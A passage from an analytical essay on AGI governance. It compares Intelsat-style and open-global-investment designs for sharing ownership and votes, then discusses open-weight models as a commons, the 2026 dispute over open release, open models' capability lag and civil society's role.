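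Both patterns may fit AGI poorly. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar point out that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science. The table uses the most detailed version of the Intelsat pattern, which comes from a 2026 Forethought note, also by MacAskill.

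| | Manhattan pattern | CERN pattern | Intelsat pattern | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | One government | Member governments | Governments, plus companies and individuals without votes | Private investors, funds and governments |
| Voting rule | None | One vote per country | Votes follow equity; two-thirds for major decisions | Votes follow shares, and some shares carry many votes |
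| Security | Secrecy, vetted staff | Hard to achieve with open, multinational staff | Encrypted weights in several pieces, shared kill switches | Company security, vetting if the host state insists, perhaps shared kill switches |
| Host state's powers | Complete | Limited by treaty | A majority of votes and half the computing power | Can regulate or halt the work, but promises not to seize the company |
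| Who can veto | The government | No single member, unless members require consensus | The United States; on major decisions, also any four of nine founders | The company and the host government |

### How Intelsat shared out votes

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. A member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. Bostrom describes votes as proportional to both investment and use, so the countries with the most at stake had the most influence.

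The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, partly because the founders also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them. The US share could never fall below 50.5 percent, so the United States could block any decision.

However, the United States needed another 12.5 percent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so it had to win over at least one European country. The requirement fell to 8.5 percent if a deadlock over certain matters, such as budgets, contracts or launches, lasted 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not stop one that Canada, Australia and Japan all supported. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

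COMSAT, a private company that Congress created in 1962, managed the Intelsat system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

The United States could have built Intelsat's network alone. According to Forethought, it chose partners mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have undermined. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated the best terms they could. The main concession they won was a US promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT. Members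 privatised Intelsat in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken some of its business.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan, which he calls a work in progress, would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

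The United States would get 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries in good standing, including non-members that follow the rules, would share 10 percent. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity, so the United States could settle ordinary matters alone.

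Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes. The US might be able to reach that threshold alone with its 52 percent of the equity. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only the remaining 77 percent could vote, because company shares carry no votes. The US would then have 67.5 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds.

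A separate rule requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree as well would do more to restrain the United States. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block it. The main text of Forethought's note includes this rule, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, so allies who signed the draft as written could lose their best protection.

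The plan also protects the allies physically. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect the weights better in storage than in use, because engineers ordinarily have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and the United States could seize the data centres on its soil while the model was running.

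Countries outside the project would be rewarded for staying out of the race. Those that did not train models above 10²⁷ computing operations without permission, and did not attack members, would be in good standing. They could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share the 10 percent of equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06 percent of the equity without paying anything.

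Kenya would probably have little say, however. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, and under the draft treaty non-members would get a share of the profits but no influence over decisions. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade, so agreeing to them would not be a fully free choice. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

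Forethought suggests that the United States might accept even these limits because a joint project would share the cost, attract researchers who would not work for a purely American project and secure the country's supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own AGI. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The allies' control of chipmaking gives them more bargaining power than Europe had over satellites.

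American allies would have less to gain from a promise to renegotiate than Intelsat's members did. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's members accepted a similar delay because they all expected the American lead to shrink. AGI could make that lead grow, which would give the United States less reason to give up votes. An ally should therefore bargain hard for votes at the start.

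### One percent of the shares, 85 percent of the votes

Open global investment does not need a founding treaty. In Bostrom's main example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares on a stock exchange. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy them, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The design could also work with several companies, and Bostrom takes no position on whether a single company would be better.

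AGI Corp would decide what to build and sell, but the US government could block a product or halt development until the company met the government's safety standards. In return for investors' money, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could regulate AGI Corp's products within their borders and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centres there.

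Bostrom also suggests giving foreign governments a shared kill switch. Each would use a cryptographic key to send regular messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six governments would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. This would deter the United States from seizing the company, but it would also let six foreign governments switch off an American industry.

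Voting power would depend on the class of share. In Bostrom's illustration, all three classes earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive class C shares.

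Suppose AGI Corp has 100 shares, with 90 in class A, 9 in class B and 1 in class C.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 90 | 7.6 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 90 | 7.6 |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84.7 |

If every share earns the same profit, class C shareholders get 1 percent of the profits but cast about 85 percent of the votes. A foreign government that bought 20 percent of the company in class A shares would have 1.7 percent of the votes. Someone with 60 percent of the class C shares, or 0.6 percent of the company, could outvote everyone else.

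A 20 percent limit on each country's shares would not prevent this, so the limit would have to apply to votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread. But the different classes exist to separate profits from votes, and founders who want to keep control have strong reason to separate them as far as they can. So even if we knew who owned AGI Corp, we would know little about who controlled it until we knew who held class C.

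### Would open investment be more equal?

Bostrom argues that his design would be fairer than a US government project. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a US project would leave the other 95.8 percent with no ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

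To calculate the Gini coefficient, economists line people up from poorest to richest and plot what fraction of the total the poorest 10 percent hold, then the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If B is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B. If all Americans had equal stakes in a US project and nobody else had any, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of the world's people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high, so B would be 0.021 and the coefficient about 0.96.

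Bostrom suggests a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. Standard databases do not measure this inequality precisely, so he starts from the figure for world wealth, about 0.89, and raises it a little because rich people own an even larger fraction of shares than of wealth. On these figures, open investment is the more equal arrangement.

The estimate for shares looks low to me. If a fraction x of the world's people own all the shares, and the coefficient among those owners is g, the worldwide coefficient is 1 − x(1 − g). If one person in five owned shares and the coefficient among owners was 0.8, the worldwide figure would be 0.96, the same as for the US project. With the same inequality among owners, 45 percent of the world's people would have to own shares for the figure to fall to 0.91. I made up these inputs, but they show that the conclusion depends on a number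 that nobody has measured well.

However, Bostrom was generous to the US project when he assumed that all Americans would benefit equally. If the coefficient among Americans was also 0.8, the worldwide figure would be 0.99, so open investment would still do better if we judged both arrangements by the same standard.

That conclusion is about who owns shares in general, and AGI Corp's profits might go to different people. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early investors usually hold most of them. Taxes would spread the profits more widely. Bostrom expects governments around the world to tax AGI Corp's shareholders and spend the money on their citizens, but he acknowledges that most of the tax on the company itself would go to the United States.

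Control could be even more unequal. If a few founders held all of class C in the example above, and other people held classes A and B as unequally as Bostrom thinks they hold shares today, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. That is more unequal than a US project that gave every American an equal say, which would have a coefficient of 0.96. Even 0.99 understates the inequality of control, because someone with a majority of the votes wins every ordinary decision, however evenly the other votes are spread.

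Many shareholders also leave their voting to others. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three large asset managers, control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest US companies. Bostrom compares this with representative democracy, in which citizens hand decisions to politicians. But voters can remove a politician, while savers can only move their money elsewhere. The Gini comparison is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a US government project would represent humanity, but it does not show that AGI Corp would.

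### Why Bostrom thinks it could happen

Feasibility is a better argument for open global investment than equality is. Private companies already lead AI development and take foreign money, so moving towards this design would mean widening ownership and strengthening investors' rights. An international project would need a treaty, large amounts of public money and the cooperation of companies that stood to lose their independence. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a comparison that mixes Bostrom's judgements with Algon's own, estimates that open investment would take months to set up, while the other new designs would take years.

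Bostrom also wants to give powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement. Politicians and wealthy families with shares in AGI Corp would lose money if a government seized it. A rival country that owned shares would benefit from AGI Corp's success, so it might race less hard or have less reason to sabotage the project. Multinational companies do something similar when they take on prominent local families as partners in countries with weak courts.

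Bostrom's plan is feasible because it requires very little of the people who already hold power, and for the same reason it would change little. He accepts this, describing the current situation as a rough approximation of his model and presenting the model partly as a reason not to nationalise AI. He also grants that some countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because an official collaboration between governments could seem more legitimate than a foreign company and might spare them US taxes. He intends his design only for the period before superintelligence, after which he expects governance to need more fundamental change.

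### Would a shareholder's rights survive?

Foreign investors would have to trust the United States not to take the company from them. In the August 2025 version of his paper, Bostrom argues that US law protects property better than it protects treaties. If Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, US courts follow the statute, and the other country has no remedy in those courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it.

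One of his own examples suggests that protection might be worth little. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux Nation, but it seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land back.

The Sioux won their case under the same constitutional right that would protect AGI Corp's shareholders, but winning took a century and got them only an offer of money. A government that bought shares to influence AGI would be in much the same position. Compensation could repay its investment but would not restore its vote, and by the time a court ruled, AGI might already have changed the balance of power.

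Some Americans are already calling for seizure. In the opinion column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the government to nationalise AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". The demand could spread if AI put many people out of work while making shareholders rich. Bostrom expects that pressure, and his remedies include laws, treaties, data centres abroad and the shared kill switch. The last two could make the company harder to seize, but each foreign site would also give thieves another place to attack.

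Other critics doubt that the US government can credibly promise anything on this scale. Bostrom replies that investors still buy US bonds, so they must trust its financial commitments. Those purchases are evidence that investors expect the government to repay its debts, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a company it considered vital to national security. Officials can also do a lot of damage without taking any property, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic's models.

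AGI Corp would also need close supervision. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very fast, and suggests placing officials inside the company or setting up a permanent oversight board. The more closely the government supervised AGI Corp, the less foreign investors would trust its promise to leave the company alone. Bostrom recognises this tension and proposes extra safeguards for shareholders, but no safeguard would remove it entirely.

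### Shareholders, founders and people without savings

Shareholders usually want profit, and a company racing for profit may cut corners on safety. Bostrom answers that AGI would affect more than shareholders' dividends. Someone with children and a small stake in AGI Corp has a good reason to vote against a reckless release. A public benefit charter would give directors more room to put safety first, and the government could still block the release.

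This is plausible for investors whose holdings are small and spread across the world, but they would have few of the votes. We also know little about how large investors would use their votes. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) reports that the field has paid little attention to them. To begin addressing this, the Initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries.

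Shareholders might also lose control of their own company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Bostrom's main safeguard is to give the host government a veto as well. The veto would help only if officials had secured the same AI systems or could keep up with a company whose AI was far better than theirs.

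Wei Dai, another critic of the proposal, objects that it would reward founders and early investors for developing AGI despite the danger. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because he thought it would add to the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that societies don't usually confiscate money that people made under the existing rules, and that blame is a better response than confiscation. Governments could still tax enormous gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 percent on income above $1 trillion, as long as the rate did not approach 100 percent.

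His reply is reasonable about money, since tax can reduce a fortune after it is made, but tax doesn't reduce the founders' votes. A founder who paid a very high tax on profits but kept the class C shares would still control AGI Corp. Shareholders could limit that power by reducing the number of votes per share or by making class C shares lose their extra votes when sold, but the founders would probably have to agree.

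People without savings would have almost no influence. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion, 1 percent of it would cost $50 billion, more than most poor countries could spare. That money would buy class A shares with less than 0.1 percent of the votes in the example above. Bostrom calls the inequity unfortunate but says the same people would probably have even less say in a private American company or a US government project. He adds that charities, religious organisations and national funds could buy shares on their behalf.

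Bostrom is right that the realistic alternatives are bad too, but MacAskill's plan is at least somewhat better here because it sets aside equity for countries that pay nothing. AGI Corp could do the same by giving shares to a fund for poorer countries when it first went public. Bostrom mentions a fund under UN control as an ideal case. This would make the design fairer, but existing owners would have to give up part of their stake, so it would be harder to persuade them to accept it.

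### Rivals who build anyway

Owning shares in a foreign AGI company might not satisfy a great power. As Bostrom acknowledges, the United States could accept China's money and then refuse to sell it the most capable systems. China would profit from AGI Corp while falling behind in military power, so it would probably keep developing its own AGI. Bostrom replies that a US government project or a closely held company would give China even more reason to compete. Shares might at least make China's own effort a little less urgent, and could matter more if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

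The effect on a rival would probably be small. A Chinese leader who feared American AGI would hardly be reassured by dividends that the United States could freeze in a crisis, as US law already allows it to do with foreign assets. The other joint designs have the same weakness unless governments also agree to ban competing projects. An Intelsat for AGI would try to stop such projects by shutting countries that broke its limits out of AI-related trade. That might work on a small country that relied on imported chips and models, but much less well on China, which has its own AI industry. A rival developer could also release its weights openly, which would let people in every country run and modify the model without buying a share in the joint project or asking its owners.

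## Can openly released AI be governed as a commons?

An AI model that anyone can download becomes a commons only if the people who produce and use it also make and enforce its rules. Open-weight AI seems well suited to this kind of governance because thousands of volunteers, students and small companies already build on the same models.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders use it, and one more cow would earn its owner $100 but do $150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, $15, so he gains $85 by adding the cow, while the group as a whole loses $50. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons, and many people concluded that such resources had to be either divided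 into private property or controlled by the state.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, where anyone can use a resource and nobody makes rules for it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and alpine pastures, some of which local communities had run for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, only residents could send cows to the summer pasture, and only as many as they could feed through the winter.

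Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tended to share eight features. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to AI. In plain words, they are:

1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules on use suit local conditions, and people who benefit also contribute work, money or materials.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
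4. The users, or people who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on one another.
5. Someone who breaks a rule gets a mild penalty at first and a heavier one for serious or repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets the community make its own rules.
8. In a large system, small groups run their own affairs within larger bodies.

### What is scarce when copying is free

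Hardin's tragedy, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture, can't happen to model weights, because downloading a model doesn't use up the original. Ostrom and Charlotte Hess considered the same problem for knowledge in general in 2007, and concluded that people can't use up information but can run short of the labour and equipment that keep it useful.

Computing power is the clearest case of a limited resource, since a chip training one model can't train another at the same time. Data needs people to remove duplicates, record where each text came from and check that its owners consented. Software needs maintenance, because a library that nobody updates stops working as other programs change. Benchmarks need a continuing supply of new questions, because once the old ones have leaked into training data, a model can score well by having seen the answers.

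Developers notice these shortages. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 percent of about 1,400 developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing power as a challenge with open models, and 24 percent named maintenance and updates. Only 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough.

In an AI commons, people are more likely to contribute too little than to take too much. A large company can build a profitable product on a software library maintained by a few volunteers without giving them anything. If the volunteers stop maintaining it, everyone who relies on it is worse off.

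### Forty places to look for a commons

Garrido-Merchán sorts AI into five layers that people could hold in common: data, computing power, models, energy, and a layer of knowledge and evaluation that includes benchmarks and shared software. He crosses these with eight functions taken from Ostrom's principles, giving a grid of forty cells. An institution counts as a commons only if it lets a defined community set the rules for at least one layer, instead of leaving them to an owner or a regulator.

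The grid helps show what an institution lacks. A data cooperative, which works like a credit union for personal data, lets its members vote on how others use their data, but it usually has no chips. Public computing schemes provide computing power, but their users don't govern it. The US National AI Research Resource and its European counterpart, EuroHPC, offer researchers computing time and can measure how they use it, but officials decide who is eligible.

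Garrido-Merchán also rates each cell's development on a four-point scale. Data institutions score highest overall, while energy and graduated sanctions score lowest. Most AI communities can expel a member but have no milder penalty. He calls the ratings a map and not a measurement, and they reflect his own reading of the literature.

His main conclusion is that a commons covering only one layer is fragile, because someone else can close off the layers it lacks. For example, volunteers might assemble an excellent dataset in a rare language, but the company that lends them chips might keep the trained model. He argues that lasting commons combine several layers. The reasoning is sound, but he has little evidence about what lasts. His chief example of a model built in common is BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022 and built by a workshop that ran for only about a year, whereas Ostrom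 could draw on centuries of records.

### Who decides in fourteen open projects

In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia to find out how open projects run in practice. They started with models that were heavily downloaded and adapted on the sharing platform Hugging Face, then added projects known for working in the open. Two researchers coded each interview, and the team sent the results to the interviewees to check. The sample favours well-known, successful projects and includes only developers, who may have described their own projects generously.

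The team found five forms of organisation.

| Form | Example | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | Meta |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, which signs contracts with most outside contributors |
| Several institutions | Germany's OpenGPT-X | Ten partners, each with a role set out in a grant agreement |
| Volunteers with a nonprofit | SpeakLeash's Polish model, Bielik | The founders, on how to train the model |
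| Volunteers with a company | BigScience's BLOOM | The chief scientific officer of Hugging Face |

The wider community did not have the final say in any of these examples. SpeakLeash has about 3,500 passive and 100 active members on the chat platform Discord. They have built tools for collecting data and answered more than 60,000 survey questions about toxic language, but they do not decide how to train the model. At EleutherAI, another nonprofit, volunteers can start their own projects, and staff sometimes ask them to lead official ones. But the core team keeps control of its two main software libraries ("We are the decision makers," EleutherAI's interviewee said) because thousands of people depend on them.

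Developers gave practical reasons for this. Training a model takes rare skills and a large block of expensive computing time, which someone has to plan in advance. A SpeakLeash developer thought it would be wasteful to involve 300 people. The EleutherAI interviewee felt that BigScience had suffered from being run by committee, which took a lot of time and produced compromise instead of agreement.

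After a model is released, anyone can take part by adapting it, testing it or reporting faults. By then, the developers have chosen the data, the design and the safeguards. Ostrom's third principle, that people should be able to change the rules they live under, is therefore hardest to apply before release, when developers make the most important decisions.

Linåker and colleagues found it striking that safety hardly came up. They asked about collaboration, so this is weak evidence that the projects neglected safety, but it suggests that these communities were not used to governing safety together.

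### Llama and BLOOM against Ostrom's principles

BLOOM is probably the closest a large language model has come to being produced by a commons. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations worked on it in specialised groups, and the French government subsidised their use of a public supercomputer. Meta, by contrast, developed Llama largely in-house and then released the weights. A rough scoring of the two projects, based mainly on interviews, shows how much difference the community made.

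| Principle | Llama | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: the licence defines the model, but users are not members of anything | Partly: the project had members, but anyone can use the result |
| Benefits matched by contributions | No: most users owe nothing | Partly: volunteers gave work, but later users owe nothing |
| A say in the rules | No: users can make requests, which Meta may ignore | Partly: working groups discussed choices, but Hugging Face had the final say |
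| Monitoring | Barely: Meta can count downloads and published adaptations | Partly: the project documented how it built the model, but can't see private use |
| Graduated sanctions | Barely: Meta can enforce its licence in court | Barely: the licence restricts harmful uses |
| Settling disputes | No: Meta decides | Partly: working groups could compromise during the project |
| Freedom to organise | Partly: users can form groups, but Meta's licence still binds them | Yes: the French state supported the project |
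| Groups within groups | No: people who adapt Llama have no say over the next version | Yes, while the project lasted |

Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM more favourably, as strong on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice. The rating for collective choice is hard to accept, because the interviews show that a Hugging Face officer could overrule a thousand volunteers. Only Hugging Face staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, so the company also controlled the project's scarcest resource.

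BLOOM still scores much better than Llama, but nearly all of its advantage comes from before release. BLOOM's community governed the model's development, though it has little more control than Meta over what people do with their copies.

Suppose a man in a fishing village takes more than his share of the fish. His neighbours see his boat go out at night, so they warn him, then fine him, and finally bar him from the harbour. Each penalty works because he needs the harbour and they can see what he is doing. Now suppose he downloads an openly released model and retrains it to write fraudulent emails. Nobody sees him do it. If investigators trace the emails to him, members of the project that released the model can remove him from their forum and delete anything he has uploaded, but he still has a working copy of the model.

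Meta's interviewee said that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and had published about 60,000 adapted versions. The count of adapted versions excludes unpublished ones, and people with something to hide are unlikely to publish theirs.

The community's remaining power is to refuse an offender things that are still scarce, such as computing time, technical help or early access to the next version. These penalties matter to a university or a start-up that wants to keep working with the project, but very little to a criminal who already has a good enough model.

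A community can keep more control if it doesn't release everything. According to Mozilla, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Hospitals can train a shared model through federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own patients' records and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model. The hospitals know who the members are and can expel one that sends corrupted updates. Both arrangements resemble Törbel's pasture more than Llama does, because they exclude outsiders. An AI project that wants Ostrom's kind of self-government may have to give up some openness.

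### What a licence can enforce

Developers can attach rules to a model through its licence, but the most open licences contain hardly any. RedMonk (2026), an industry research firm, reserves "fully open" for models under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Two common ones, Apache and MIT, let anyone use a model for any purpose, commercial or not. The OSI's definition rules out licences that discriminate against a field of work, so a licence that forbids military use doesn't qualify as open source.

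BLOOM's developers chose a Responsible AI License, which restricts harmful uses. Because a commons needs rules, this made BLOOM more like a commons, but less like open-source software. Llama's licence serves Meta's interests more directly. People who publish an adapted version must keep "Llama" in its name, and users above certain thresholds need a special licence.

Such terms can work against an established company, which has lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, but they do little against someone who can't be found or who lives where the developer is unlikely to sue. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which come from a training process rather than a human author. If it doesn't, the licensor would have to rely on a contract, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party. Garrido-Merchán lists the enforceability of Responsible AI licences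 among the open problems.

Some licences are designed to make users contribute. Under a share-alike licence, anyone who publishes an improved version must release it on the same terms. This is a sensible answer to free-riding, but it works only if others can tell who has used the model, and a company that runs a modified copy on its own servers may never publish anything.

Licences also can't supply information that the developer withholds. The OSI's separate definition of open-source AI requires enough detail about the training data for others to study and modify the system properly. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided that detail. A Swiss public consortium has shown that such disclosure is possible by releasing a national model's weights, data and training code.

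### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and officials in Washington considered restricting such models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging them not to (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

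According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that his company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He said that it was hard to apply guardrails to these models or monitor their use, and called for mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and points out that it has never released one. Commercial interests are involved throughout the dispute, as Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one.

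The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October it was moving towards narrower measures, such as restricting government purchases of them, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Supporters of open release argue that it disperses power. In the letter published by Microsoft (2026), the companies describe open weights as a way to encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models support this argument, because nobody could have cut off a hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers.

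But letting more people use a model doesn't give them the ability to make one. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that supposedly open AI often doesn't change who holds power, because a few companies still control the data and chips. Use is concentrated too. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 percent of downloads. Open release does benefit users, but they still inherit the choices made by the developers of a few popular models.

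Another argument for openness is that outsiders can scrutinise an open-weight model for as long as they like, without the developer's permission or the risk that it will change overnight. Supporters sometimes compare this with open-source software, but the comparison is only partly fair. Many people can read open-source code, and a repair reaches everyone in the next update. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in the same way, and people who have downloaded a faulty model may never replace it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, conclude that open weights do not solve every accountability problem. They are still better for independent research than a model that outsiders can study only on its owner's terms.

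Governments outside the United States and China are often more interested in independence. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight model Gemma as the basis for its national model. A Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine can keep using and changing its copy whatever Google does, which is valuable to a country at war.

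Anyone who relies on an openly released model will still need someone to release a better one in a year or two. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article, counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, and warns that many others will need a new base if Meta keeps its best models closed. The Centre for Future Generations adds that a Europe that relied uncritically on Chinese models would only replace one dependency with another. This concern applies more to future models than to the copies Europeans already have.

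The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan writes that unless governments and developers make real progress on standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", though she thinks openness and safety can be compatible. The danger of misuse is also becoming more concrete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

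Defenders of openness reply that releases should be judged by marginal risk, meaning how much harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was little evidence of added risk for the most commonly cited kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is the right measure, but their finding concerned much weaker models than those of late 2026, so it can't establish how much risk the newer ones add. Security teams can use the same models to find and repair software flaws, but this helps only if the repairs reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.

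Another objection is that bans would stop honest users but not criminals. A commentary in Tech Policy Press replies that most people have to download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that controls can still work after publication, but only at such chokepoints. These controls would make a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run, but would do much less to stop a well-equipped group that had saved a copy or found one abroad. The pre-release tests that Amodei proposes would come early enough to help, but only with developers in countries that require them.

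### How long before everyone has it?

This dispute matters more the closer open-weight models are to the leading closed models. If they were ten years behind, a release would rarely add much danger or much independence. In late 2026, they were only months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between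 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured lag depends heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real ability. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the most capable systems is greater.

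For misuse, open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity matters more than their lag on a general index. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated it at six to seven months.

If Barry's lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027, six to seven months after Astra's release, and use it without OpenAI's monitoring. This date is only a projection, because developers may fall further behind or decide not to release such a model. But it gives a rough idea of how long software companies, hospitals and water plants have to repair the flaws that Astra can find.

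## What can civil society groups do without law or ownership?

Most civil society groups own no weights, chips or data centres, and no legislature has given them power over the companies that do. Unlike volunteers who build an open AI model, they have no model of their own to make rules about. Under the civil society model of governance, they try to influence the companies as evaluators, litigants, campaigners or representatives of the public.

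Some of these groups rely on expertise. People listen to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, because its staff know how to examine an AI system and where a test can go wrong. Campaigners rely more on moral principle, such as the idea that nobody should gamble with other people's lives. A citizens' assembly claims to represent the public because its organisers choose members who resemble the wider population. None of these groups can give a developer orders, so they succeed only if a company, a court or an official acts on what they say.

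### Evaluators inside the company

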